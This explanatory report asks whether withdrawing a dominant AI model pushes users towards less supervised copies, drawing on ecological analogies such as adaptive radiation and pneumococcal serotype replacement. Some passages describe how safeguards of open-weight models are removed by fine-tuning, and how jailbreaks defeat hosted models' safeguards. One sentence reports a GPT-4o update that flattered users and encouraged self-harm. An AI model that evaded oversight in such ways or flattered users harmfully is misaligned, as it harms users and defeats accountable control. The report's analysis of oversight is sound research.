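# What fills the niche when a dominant AI model is withdrawn or banned

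## What withdrawing a model means and what can replace it

Withdrawing an AI model means ending or narrowing people's access to it. Its developer may retire it, a government may order it off the market, or a website that distributes it may delete the files. Withdrawals are common. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, switched off eight models between January and November 2026, according to its retirement schedule, *Model deprecations*.

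Withdrawing a model matters more when the model is dominant, meaning that it has the largest share of use for some purpose or that developers have built more models from it than from any other. People who relied on it may drop the task, switch to a rival, or use a copy or modified version that nobody supervises. Their options depend first on who has copies of the model.

### Weights, copies and derivatives

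A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model. A hosted model runs only on computers that its provider controls, and users send it requests through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface for other software. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because most developers who publish weights do not publish the training code or the data.

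People who have a model's weights can make new models from them, called derivatives. *Model Cards*, a documentation page of Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, has labels for four kinds. A fine-tune is a copy trained further on new examples, which changes its weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works only on top of the original. A merge combines two or more models into one. A compressed copy (the site calls it "quantized") stores the weights with less numerical precision, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends offering one for users with limited computing power.

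Derivatives far outnumber originals in some families. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including Granite 3.1, an IBM language model with 146 recorded derivatives. Of the 18 that came directly from IBM's original, 13 were compressed copies and 5 were fine-tunes. Fine-tunes are downloaded more, however, accounting for 21 percent of the site's downloads against 4 percent for compressed copies, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). For newer image generators and language models, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that developers overwhelmingly choose adapters. This matters when a model is withdrawn, because an adapter is useless to anyone who cannot get the original.

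A fork is a discontinued open-weight model that outsiders maintain with their own updates. Outsiders can't fork a hosted model unless its weights leak, so those who want a close substitute have to build a replica, a new model trained to do what the unavailable one did.

### Five kinds of withdrawal

| Kind | Example | Do existing copies keep working? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retires a model | Anthropic shut down Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 | Hosted: no. Open-weight: yes |
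| The developer narrows access | OpenAI dropped GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and left it in the API | Yes, for those who still have a way in |
| A government orders it off | A US directive of 12 June 2026 covered Claude Fable 5 | Hosted: no, while the order lasts. Open-weight: yes, even if using them becomes illegal |
| A hosting site deletes it | Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people | Yes, wherever someone has saved one |
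| The developer stops releasing open versions | Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights | Yes, but they get no official successor |

Retirement is usually the most orderly of these. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and names a replacement, which for Sonnet 4.5 was Claude Sonnet 5.5. After the retirement date, requests to the old model fail. The date can differ between platforms, because some cloud platforms run by Amazon and Google set their own. Anthropic keeps the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point, so only it can reverse a retirement.

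OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. It first removed the model when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after some paying subscribers asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth. The second removal, which OpenAI (2026) announced two weeks ahead, ended access through ChatGPT but left the API unchanged, so programmers could still use the model after ordinary subscribers lost access.

A government order can work much faster. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled the model for every customer on the day the directive arrived, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that it restored access on 1 July. Anthropic could act that quickly because the model was hosted. If a government gave the same order about an open-weight model, it could stop the official downloads and penalise companies that kept offering the model,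 but copies already on people's computers would still run.

Deletion by a hosting site has the same limit, but it can still matter a great deal because so much distribution runs through a few sites. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) described Hugging Face as a potentially influential "chokepoint" for AI policy when the site held about 300,000 models, far fewer than it holds now.

When a company stops releasing open models, users keep the ones they already have, but those models age. Anyone could download Meta's earlier models, and people who had built on them kept them. Muse Spark, by contrast, was mainly a tool for Meta's own products at launch, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta partly reversed this on 15 October 2026, when it published the weights of a version with additional safety training, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).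 Its strongest models, the Muse Wonder line, remain closed (Lambert, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026).

### Four powers of oversight

Oversight of a model is the ability of an accountable party to monitor how people use it, limit that use, correct the model when it goes wrong, and recall it. An accountable party has all four powers over some replacements, and one or two in a weakened form over others.

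A hosted rival normally has all four. Its provider receives every request and can log it, screen it, filter the answer or close the account. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. A provider can also correct or recall a hosted model directly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that outside evaluators found excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had no means of recalling and that has more than 3 million downloads a month.

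Providers do not always use these powers well, and some users defeat them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through the provider's own fine-tuning service, and that providers have a limited view of what people finally do with the output. Anthropic concedes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. The rival may also be based in another country, in which case whoever has the four powers may not answer to the government that ordered the withdrawal.

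When a developer officially releases an open-weight model, it cannot track or recall the copies that people run on their own machines. It can try to limit use in advance, though. Muse Spark Open has safety training built into its weights, and its licence binds users to an acceptable-use policy. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. The training is only a slightly firmer barrier than the licence. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove. If a model needs correcting after release, the developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make people install it.

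Whether anyone can monitor or limit the use of a copy depends on where it runs. Together AI, Fireworks and several other companies offer Muse Spark Open as an online service, and each can monitor and limit its own customers. A hospital that ran the model on its own servers could do the same for its staff. A private person who runs the same file has no supervisor. The hardware for that is no longer unusual. Meta says that two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers can hold the entire model, which has 816 billion weights.

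An anonymous derivative, a modified version whose maker cannot be identified, has no accountable party to exercise any of the four powers. Only the sites that host it still have some control, and they can delete its page. Bengio and colleagues consider deletion a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but one that motivated people can overcome by looking for a copy elsewhere. Researchers are developing hidden marks in the weights that would let them trace a derivative to its parent, but these marks do not yet reliably survive modification.

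People need little skill to end up with a model of this kind. Tse and colleagues describe how one capable team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can unintentionally weaken safeguards. A derivative may therefore be less safe than its parent even if its maker only wanted it to write better medical notes.

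### Three measurable questions

Whether withdrawals push people towards less supervised AI is a compound question, and evidence on one part of it often passes for evidence on the whole. It breaks down into three parts that researchers can measure separately:

1. How much of the use stops?
2. Where does the rest go?
3. Does the replacement have less oversight than the model it replaced?

Answering the first part requires counting activity across all available models before and after the withdrawal, since requests to the withdrawn model fall by definition. It also requires estimating what would have happened anyway, because users leave an ageing model every month. The second part requires data on rivals' traffic, data on downloads, or surveys of former users. The third requires comparing the four powers one at a time and weighting each destination by how much use moved there. A user who switches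 from one hosted model to another has changed supplier but may not have lost any oversight.

A gap in the available records affects all three. Providers can count requests to hosted models, but nobody can count requests to a model on a private computer. Downloads are a poor substitute because a single download may serve one person or a company with thousands of customers. Use that moves to a private copy can therefore look the same as use that has stopped, so a study that relies only on hosted traffic will tend to overstate how effective withdrawals were.

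The claim being tested is that restricting a model leads to successors with less oversight. It borrows from evolutionary biology the idea of adaptive radiation, in which one lineage splits rapidly into many forms, each suited to a different niche (for a model, the set of uses it serves). The argument is that demand outlasts the withdrawn model, and that its weights are already in circulation or people know how to train a replica. Makers of derivatives and replicas then compete for the users left behind, and some attract them by dropping the original's limits. The evidence that people make such models is solid, since Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The claim that withdrawal causes people to make them is much less secure, because people also make such versions of models that nobody has withdrawn.

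The opposite claim is that removal reduces use and that most people accept a supervised substitute. The main argument for this claim is convenience. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o are also consistent with it. By January 2026 only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, and OpenAI says the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2, which the company also hosts. But GPT-4o was no longer dominant by then, and the figure dates from before the removal, so it doesn't show what the last 0.1 percent did afterwards.

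Both claims could be true of the same withdrawal. Most users might settle for a hosted rival while a few move to versions without safeguards, and those few might include the people the withdrawal was supposed to stop. A withdrawal would count against the first claim if unsupervised versions gained users no faster afterwards than before. It would count against the second if total use recovered quickly and a large part of the recovery was on models that no accountable party can monitor, limit, correct or recall.

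## Adaptive radiation and the other ways an ecological niche is refilled

When a dominant species dies out, many new species may evolve quickly, an existing rival may spread into the niche, or some of the resources may go unused for millions of years. The idea that restricting an AI model produces many successors assumes the first outcome. The analogy has some surface appeal because AI models also form family trees, but biologists reserve the term "adaptive radiation" for a fairly narrow class of events and disagree about how far extinctions cause them.

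### What counts as an adaptive radiation

The textbook example of adaptive radiation is Darwin's finches, about 15 species, nearly all of them on the Galápagos Islands. They descend from one ancestor that arrived from South America perhaps 3 million years ago. The ground finch with the thickest beak cracks the toughest seeds, and a smaller-beaked relative eats small ones. Cactus finches have longer beaks and feed on nectar, while warbler-finches catch insects.

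The most widely accepted definition comes from the biologist Dolph Schluter, who in 2000 described adaptive radiation as the evolution of ecological diversity within a rapidly multiplying lineage. Gillespie, Bennett and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Adaptive Radiations Across Space, Time, and Taxa*, give the four criteria that go with it:

1. **Common ancestry.** The species descend from one ancestor.
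2. **A match between form and environment.** Species that live on different things have correspondingly different bodies or behaviour, as with beaks and seeds.
3. **Usefulness of the traits.** The difference has to help. A thick beak must make a bird better at opening hard seeds, since a match alone could be a coincidence.
4. **Rapid splitting.** New species form unusually fast while the differences are developing.

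Few groups meet all four criteria. The sea snakes of the genus *Hydrophis* meet the first three, but their rate of species formation does not increase, according to *Using a null hypothesis framework to test expectations of disparity*. Theory also predicts an early burst of change that slows as the niches fill, but even the famous cases often lack this pattern. *What defines an adaptive radiation?* cites a comparison of many radiations in which early bursts in body form were rare.

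Some biologists therefore drop the requirement of speed. Losos (2010), in *Adaptive Radiation, Ecological Opportunity, and Evolutionary Determinism*, applies the term to any lineage whose members have diverged into a variety of adaptive forms. Schluter's definition is stricter, which makes it a better test. New forms don't meet it, however many there are, if they come from unrelated ancestors or all live on the same resource.

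### Ecological opportunity

The usual explanation for a radiation is ecological opportunity, which Schluter loosely defined as "a wealth of evolutionarily accessible resources little used by competing taxa" (taxa are groups of organisms). Losos lists four ways a species can gain access to such resources, all described by the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson in 1953. New resources may appear, as when grasses evolved and the ancestors of horses began to exploit them. The species that used the resources may die out. A species may reach an island where the resources lie unused, or it may evolve a trait, such as wings, that lets it use resources it could not use before.

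Extinction is the route to adaptive radiation that resembles removing an AI model, but much of the research on living radiations concerns islands and lakes. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed specialists on living groups such as Hawaiian spiders and African cichlid fishes, and 78 percent of the answers gave colonisation of a new place as the route to radiation. The survey did not examine extinction as a trigger.

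Opportunity does not guarantee a radiation either. Darwin's finches are the only Galápagos birds that have diversified to any extent, although mockingbirds have lived there just as long. Losos gives several possible reasons. The right resources may be missing, or earlier arrivals may already have taken them. The place may be too small for populations to separate, and birds, lizards and snails rarely form new species on islands below a certain size. Some groups also seem to change less readily than others, and the mockingbirds' relatives elsewhere show little variety too.

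Losos acknowledges that nobody can reliably measure ecological opportunity beforehand, so the concept has little use in predicting which groups will radiate. Biologists tend to recognise an opportunity because a radiation followed, so they cannot then cite that opportunity as evidence of what caused the radiation.

An opening exists only in relation to a particular organism. The glossary of *Diversification in evolutionary arenas* requires both available niches and "niche discordance", a mismatch between the organism's current traits and what those niches demand. Without the mismatch, there is no selective pressure for anything new, because a species that already suits the opening can move in.

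Gillespie and colleagues describe the result as a race between adaptation and immigration. The Hawaiian island of Kauai rose about 5 million years ago and stood far from other high islands for about a million years, so the few lineages that reached it had time to evolve into different forms. When younger islands appeared nearby, several groups of flies, leafhoppers and spiders colonised them with forms that had already diverged on the older ones, so the new habitats filled with little new adaptation. A radiation therefore needs both unused resources and a shortage of colonists that are already adapted to use them.

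Ecologists disagree about whether a niche can be vacant. In 1957, G. Evelyn Hutchinson influentially defined a niche as the range of conditions and resources over which a particular species is distributed. By that definition, a niche without a species is a contradiction, although Hutchinson himself sometimes wrote of empty niches. Klaus Rohde instead considered a habitat to have vacant niches if more species could live there than do now.

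Rohde's evidence came from parasites on the gills of marine fish. Some fish species carry none and others about 30, even when the fish are of similar size and live in similar habitats. If every fish species could support as many parasite species as the richest one, only about 16 percent of the available niches are occupied. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and a fish with few parasites may be a worse host in ways that its size and habitat do not reveal. Critics hold that species already pack most habitats densely, so newcomers fit in mainly by dividing up existing niches. Removals would then matter a great deal, because they are one of the main ways space opens. In Rohde's view, species had room to spread before anything disappeared.

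### Mammals after the dinosaurs

The standard example of adaptive radiation after an extinction is the diversification of mammals that began 66 million years ago. The mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous eliminated about 70 percent of species, including all dinosaurs except birds. Before it, most mammals weighed less than 100 grams and few exceeded 5 kilograms, but some later land mammals reached 10,000 kilograms. The number of mammal species grew up to fourfold within several million years. Eutherians, the group that includes placental mammals such as primates and rodents, rose from 27 percent of newly appearing mammal species to 84 percent, according to *The soft explosive model of placental mammal evolution*.

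The traditional explanation for the rise in mammal diversity after the non-avian dinosaurs died out is that dinosaurs had held mammals back by competing with them or eating them. Benevento, Benson and colleagues tested this "dinosaur incumbency hypothesis" in *Early Cenozoic increases in mammal diversity cannot be explained solely by expansion*, using 1,495 species of North American fossil mammals and estimating each animal's weight from a molar tooth. If dinosaurs had been the only obstacle, diversity should have risen mostly among mammals large enough to overlap with them in size. The smallest non-avian dinosaurs weighed about 400 grams, yet the diversity of mammals under 100 grams rose about as much as that of larger ones. The researchers suggest that small mammals had more food energy available or divided resources more finely, and they point to changes in vegetation and in the mammals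 themselves.

Other mammals may have been part of the obstacle. In *Mammaliaform extinctions as a driver of the morphological radiation of Cenozoic mammals*, Brocklehurst, Panciroli and colleagues compared the physical differences between pairs of species with the amount of evolutionary change separating them. In a tightly constrained group, further change eventually stops producing new forms. Eutherians were constrained in this way during the age of dinosaurs and for more than 4 million years afterwards. The constraint then eased, even for species under 100 grams, at about the time older mammal groups were losing their variety. Brocklehurst and colleagues conclude that those groups had been occupying niches that eutherians later took over. The same test found no major shift among marsupials and their relatives, but the data for them were limited.

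Jaws show a similar turnover. Benevento, Benson and Friedman (2019), in *Patterns of mammalian jaw ecomorphological disparity during the Mesozoic/Cenozoic transition*, measured six jaw proportions in 256 species as a guide to feeding. The variety of jaws across all mammals stayed level through the extinction. Therians, which include both placentals and marsupials, gained variety while other mammals lost it, and the total did not pass its old maximum until the Eocene epoch, which began 10 million years after the extinction. Body size expanded sooner than jaw variety. Tseng, Li and Ting (2026), in *Brawn before bite in endemic Asian eutherian mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, found a similar order in 200 fossil teeth from South China, where large and varied sizes came early and the main changes in tooth shape came later. This evidence from Asia is useful because about 80 percent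 of the known land sites that record the recovery are in North America.

Researchers also dispute when placental mammals originated. No undisputed placental fossil predates the extinction, and the palaeontologist Graham Budd and the mathematician Richard Mann argue that the group began after it. Álvarez-Carretero, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the origin of animals and placental mammals*, tested this with genetic data, which can be used to date a lineage because genomes accumulate changes over time. They compared a model that allowed an origin before or after the extinction with one that allowed only an origin after it. The more restrictive model had a posterior probability of practically zero, because it would require mammal genomes to have changed about as fast as those of viruses. The preferred model put the origin at about 80 million years ago. *A timescale for placental mammal diversification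 based on Bayesian modeling* used a statistical analysis of fossils and also put the origin in the Cretaceous, though closer to the extinction.

An early origin means that the lineage already existed and had begun to split before the extinction. The extinction could still matter, because most modern orders, such as primates, appear in both analyses only around or after it. *Completing a molecular timetree of Afrotheria* (Craig, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) shows how gradual the splitting could be. In the group that contains elephants, manatees and aardvarks, the first split came 12 million years before the extinction, and the next five were spread over 16 million years on both sides of it.

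The abrupt rise in the number of species is good evidence that the extinction mattered. The evidence is much weaker for the popular account that mammals promptly evolved to replace the dinosaurs. Some mammal lineages split before the extinction, much of the new variety appeared millions of years after it, and part of the early gain came from one group of mammals replacing another.

### Replacement by a rival lineage

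Rosenzweig and McCord (1991), in *Incumbent replacement*, proposed a way for a rival group to take over without driving the established one out. The rival has what they call a key adaptation, which improves some function while impairing others less. Established species keep their places until they die out. When one does, for whatever reason, the rival group is more likely than the old group to produce the species that replaces it. The rival group can therefore take over no faster than the old species disappear.

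Their example is turtles. Early turtles had straight necks, and later groups could bend theirs and pull their heads into their shells for protection. The later groups replaced the straight-necked ones four or five times in different parts of the world, from the Cretaceous in Eurasia to the Pleistocene (the epoch of the recent ice ages) in Australia. Each replacement took millions of years. In North America, much of the replacement happened in a burst during and just after a mass extinction, as the hypothesis predicts.

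The hypothesis assumes that being established is itself an advantage. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes plentiful evidence for priority effects, in which one group keeps another out because it arrived first, not because it competes better. Losos likewise finds little fossil evidence that superior groups usually displace incumbents, and notes that introduced species rarely eliminate native ones throughout their range by competition alone. Certain bryozoans, small colonial sea animals, are among the exceptions.

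Bryozoans are also unusually easy to study. *When fossil clades 'compete'* explains that researchers can seldom show that two fossil groups lived in the same way, and that direct traces of competition rarely survive. This is one reason researchers still disagree about how dinosaurs rose to dominance. *Digestive contents and food webs record the advent of dinosaur supremacy* contrasts a model in which dinosaurs outcompeted their rivals with one in which they spread after those rivals had declined for other reasons.

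### Competitive release after vaccination

In competitive release, an existing competitor grows because whatever was suppressing it has gone, so no new species is needed. Vaccination against *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the pneumococcus, provides far better measurements of this than the fossil record could.

The pneumococcus often lives harmlessly in the nose and throat, a state called carriage. Sometimes it enters the blood and causes invasive disease, such as septicaemia or meningitis. It comes in about 100 types, or serotypes, which differ in their outer capsule. The first widely used childhood conjugate vaccine covered seven serotypes, and later ones covered ten or thirteen. Vaccination therefore suppresses the serotypes it covers but not their competitors.

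*Reduction of Streptococcus pneumoniae in upper respiratory tract cultures* found that the types in the ten-type vaccine made up 45 percent of pneumococci from respiratory samples in a Swedish county before vaccination and 12 percent in 2011–2013. The share of other types rose from 49 to 80 percent. Type 11A rose from 4 percent to become the most common type in 2011. However, a type's share can rise without an increase in its numbers. Type 3's share also rose because other types had declined, although the number of type 3 samples did not change significantly.

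Disease figures show that some of the growth was real. In the United States, invasive disease from non-vaccine types in children under two rose from 13 to 19 cases per 100,000 a year within four years of the vaccine's introduction, according to *A mathematical model of serotype replacement in pneumococcal carriage following vaccination*. The same paper describes a vaccine trial in The Gambia in which carriage of vaccine types fell and carriage of other types rose. Even so, vaccination brought a large net benefit. *Changes in serotype prevalence of Streptococcus pneumoniae in Southampton, UK* cites a modelling estimate that the vaccines prevented more than 282,000 invasive cases in the United States.

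The clearest evidence for release comes from places that changed vaccines. *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae* followed children from 2002 to 2023, as a seven-type vaccine gave way to a thirteen-type one. The six added types increased while only the first vaccine was in use and began to decline in 2010, when the second arrived. Types outside both vaccines kept rising towards a plateau. A general change in hygiene or medical care would not easily explain why the same six types rose and then fell as the vaccine's coverage changed.

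In that population, total carriage stayed fairly stable over the two decades, so other strains had largely refilled the niche. Yet invasive disease fell from 4.8 to 2.86 cases per 100,000 children, a drop of about 40 percent. Strains differ in how readily they cause invasive disease in the people who carry them, and the non-vaccine types had expanded less in disease than in carriage. Using Dutch data, Vissers, Wijmenga-Monsuur and colleagues (2018) similarly found, in *Increased carriage of non-vaccine serotypes with low invasive disease potential*, that the types spreading after vaccination were mostly ones that seldom cause serious illness.

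Replacement can also come late. *Effect of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination on Serotype-Specific Carriage and Invasive Disease* (Flasche, Van Hoek and colleagues, 2011) documents replacement in England after the seven-type pneumococcal vaccine was introduced. When the thirteen-type vaccine took over in 2010, there was little replacement in invasive disease for four years. *Pneumococcal carriage in children and their household contacts six years after introduction* (Southern, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) reports that disease from non-vaccine types then rose substantially in 2014/15, which an evaluation that stopped after three years would have missed.

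Some of the survivors were targeted lineages that had changed, rather than separate competitors. *Prophage Excision in Streptococcus pneumoniae Serotype 19A ST320 Promote Colonization* mentions a lineage, ST156, that was common before vaccination and persisted afterwards by switching to a capsule the vaccine did not cover. Anyone who counted only capsule types would have mistaken this for the decline of ST156 and the rise of another lineage.

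### How a survivor can multiply while the total falls

In the Lotka-Volterra model, the standard mathematical model of competition, the survivor's growth is different from the share of the lost population it replaces, though the two are easy to confuse.

In the model, each species has a ceiling, the number its environment could support if it lived alone. Competitors use up part of that room. Suppose species 1 has a ceiling of 960, and each member of species 2 takes up 0.4 of a place. Species 2 has a ceiling of 600, and each member of species 1 takes up 0.5 of a place. The populations stop changing when both of these hold:

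N1 = 960 − 0.4·N2

N2 = 600 − 0.5·N1

Putting the second equation into the first gives N1 = 960 − 240 + 0.2·N1, so 0.8·N1 = 720 and N1 = 900. Species 2 then has 600 − 450 = 150 members, and the two species together have 1,050.

If species 1 disappears, nothing holds species 2 below its ceiling, and it quadruples from 150 to 600. The total still falls by 43 percent, from 1,050 to 600. An observer who counted only species 2 would see this growth and could easily conclude that the removal had achieved nothing.

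The fourfold figure is large mainly because species 2 started small. The amount of replacement depends on the competition coefficient, here 0.5. Each loss from species 1 makes room for half a member of species 2, so 900 losses make room for 450 newcomers. With a coefficient of 1, species 2 would replace the lost numbers completely. With a coefficient above 1, the total population would rise, as it might when many small animals take over the food of a few large ones. Stable pneumococcal carriage corresponds to a coefficient near 1, which is plausible for strains of the same bacterium living in the same part of the body.

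Growth also takes time. The model's equation for species 2 is

dN2/dt = r·N2·(1 − (N2 + 0.5·N1)/600)

where r is its growth rate when it is rare and has no competitors. If r is 1 per year, species 2 needs about 3.3 years after the removal to reach 540, which is nine-tenths of its ceiling. A count in the first weeks would find a total of little more than 150 and would make the removal look far more effective than it eventually proves.

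Two things are missing from the model. It has no evolution, so it cannot produce a radiation, and it treats the ceilings as fixed.

### New species without new niches, and niches that stay empty

Species can also multiply without adapting to anything new. Gillespie and colleagues quote the biologist Edmund Gittenberger, who in 1991 defined non-adaptive radiation as diversification from a single ancestor "not accompanied by relevant niche differentiation". This is common among snails and salamanders that travel poorly. When their habitat breaks up, the separated populations become different species but still live in much the same way. *Live fast, diversify non-adaptively*, a study of short-lived killifishes, notes that this is more likely when the new species occupy separate areas, because they then do not compete for the same niche.

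Mating preferences can have the same effect. *Nonadaptive radiation in damselflies* explains that sexual selection can split a lineage into species that are ecologically alike, so the number of species can exceed the number of niches. A count of species would then overstate their ecological variety. The radiation can later become adaptive if similar species meet again and begin to specialise, which is one proposed history for Darwin's finches.

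Sometimes little or nothing refills the gap. Introduced pests usually leave all or many of their parasites behind, and species that could take the parasites' place may not exist in the new region or may fail to adapt. Other gaps close because the resources shrink. Tseng and colleagues cite evidence that low plant productivity after the end-Cretaceous extinction helped determine which mammals survived. Removing a species can also directly eliminate its neighbours' niches if it maintained their habitat, as burrowing sea animals do when they churn up sediment that others live in.

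Several of these patterns can occur together, as they did among mammals, so a single case may match more than one row of the table. Palaeontologists mostly count species and forms, not individuals, so the entries on total abundance for both kinds of radiation and for incumbent replacement are inferences from how each process works. Those for competitive release follow from the Lotka–Volterra model.

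| Pattern | Number of new forms | Their ancestry | Speed | Total abundance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive radiation | Many, each suited to a different niche | One recent common ancestor | Rapid splitting, though new forms need time to evolve | Recovers, and may pass the old level as new niches come into use |
| Incumbent replacement | Roughly one for each form lost | A rival lineage that was already present | No faster than the old forms disappear | Roughly unchanged |
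| Competitive release | None needed | Existing competitors | As fast as the competitors can grow | Falls if the coefficient is below 1, holds at 1, rises above 1 |
| Non-adaptive radiation | Many, but alike in what they live on | One common ancestor | Depends on how quickly populations become separated | Little change, because no new resources come into use |
| Niche stays empty or shrinks | Few or none | Not applicable | No recovery, or a very slow one | Falls and stays low |

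## Whether AI models form lineages that could radiate

AI models descend from one another, as an adaptive radiation requires, but their descent differs from biological descent in ways that affect what would happen if a dominant model were removed. The best-documented change in the dominant model family, from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen, also does not look much like a radiation.

### How researchers reconstruct family trees

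When developers upload a derivative to Hugging Face, they can label it with the model they started from. Laufer and colleagues used these labels to link 1.86 million models into family trees, some of them nearly 40 generations deep.

The labels are optional and nobody checks them. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that a missing entry or a re-upload by a third party can hide a model's real parent. They tried to infer parentage from behaviour instead. Their method relies on the fact that fine-tuning a language model on a set of examples raises the probability it assigns to them, and its descendants inherit the increase. On 25 small trees the researchers had built, the method found the right parent 74 percent of the time when they had the original training examples, compared with 13 to 17 percent for guessing.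 The method needs a list of the tasks used in training, so studies of the whole site still rely on the labels.

To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata, which lists each model's licence, languages, task and software, and which they treated as its DNA. They scored every term in a model's metadata, giving more weight to terms that few other models use. Using only fine-tunes, they then sampled pairs of siblings, parents and children, cousins and so on, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair's scores. This is 1 if the scores are in identical proportions and 0 if the models share no terms.

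Relatives resembled each other more than random pairs did, as in biology. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite result, because two siblings would differ from each other by both sets of errors, while each would differ from the parent only by its own. The siblings must therefore be changing in the same direction.

Individual traits tended to change in particular directions. The licence changed in 15 percent of parent-child pairs, and 84 percent of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. Some of these changes may breach the parent's licence terms. The listed task changed in 23 percent of pairs, and languages narrowed towards English. Child models' documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

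All of this evidence comes from descriptions, which can change without any change in what the model does. Siblings' descriptions may also look alike because their makers used the same software, which fills in parts of the text automatically. About 30 percent of derivatives had documentation that mentioned automatic generation. The sibling result held under three ways of comparing text, but none compared weights or behaviour.

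### Where model evolution departs from biology

Biological mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, and selection acts on them over many generations. AI developers choose their changes deliberately, so when a model is withdrawn, they can build a substitute for it within weeks or months.

Directed change also makes divergence less likely, because developers who see the same unmet demand may all make much the same model. The sibling result is consistent with this. A withdrawal could then produce hundreds of derivatives that all restore the same lost function, without the variety that defines an adaptive radiation.

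Merging also breaks the analogy, because it joins branches that would stay separate in most animals. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares it to sexual reproduction. He merged three specialists built on the same 7-billion-weight model, and the result answered 87 percent of questions correctly, against 81 percent for the best parent. But merging did the most damage when the parents had learned conflicting conventions, such as one answering "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". When he forced lineages to merge in every generation, accuracy fell to 27 percent by the sixth.

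A useful trait can therefore move between branches, and a merged model may have one withdrawn parent and one that is still available. This is a small complication for now, since merged models accounted for 1.3 percent of downloads in 2025 among the popular models that *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined, down from 3.8 percent in 2023. Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all the trees could join into one network if merging spreads.

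Traits can pass between models that share no weights. Developers often train one model on another's output, which is one way to build a replica. The new model may inherit a good deal of behaviour from a model that is not in its recorded ancestry.

The most important difference for withdrawals is that a species is gone when its last member dies, but a model can be restored exactly from one saved file. Old versions can also contribute to new ones. In Gilestro's experiment, lineages that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier scored 66 percent, far better than those that merged with a contemporary, although lineages that never merged did better still. He compares the stored ancestors to a seed bank. For an open-weight model, that seed bank includes every copy anyone has saved.

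### How many derivatives to expect without a ban

Popular models attract derivatives whether or not anyone restricts them. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to describe this normal growth with a formula that Dashun Wang and colleagues had devised for citations of scientific papers:

c(t) = m · (e^(λ · Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Here c(t) is the number of fine-tunes that a model has t months after its release, and m is a scaling constant, which they set to 1. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other three quantities differ from model to model:

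- Immediacy, μ, sets how soon interest peaks. Φ reaches one half after e^μ months.
- Longevity, σ, sets how far the growth is spread over time.
- Relative fitness, λ, sets how many fine-tunes the model eventually attracts. With m at 1, the total levels off at e^λ − 1.

For one version of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in July 2023, they estimated μ at practically zero, σ at 4.96 and λ at 15.32. Φ is then about 0.69 after 12 months, and the formula gives about 40,000 fine-tunes, which looks much too high. The published values for a small Qwen model give 6.4 million fine-tunes after a year, which is impossible because it is more than three times the number of models of every kind in Laufer and colleagues' data.

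The formula also failed to fit 10 of the 50 most fine-tuned models, including all six from Llama 3.1 and 3.2. When Bhandari and colleagues applied it to downloads, they predicted from 20 days of data that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, would reach 1.3 billion within 75 days. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 leading open language models, put the model's total downloads at 24.8 million roughly 16 months after its release.

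The general shape is more believable than the numbers. Laufer and colleagues found S-shaped growth in the ten largest families, and that shape alone can make a ban look as if it caused a burst. An invented model with μ = 1.5, σ = 1 and λ = 7 would have 3 fine-tunes after two months, 23 after four and 73 after six. If a government banned it at the end of the fourth month, 50 new fine-tunes would appear in the next two months, compared with 20 in the previous two, even if the ban had no effect.

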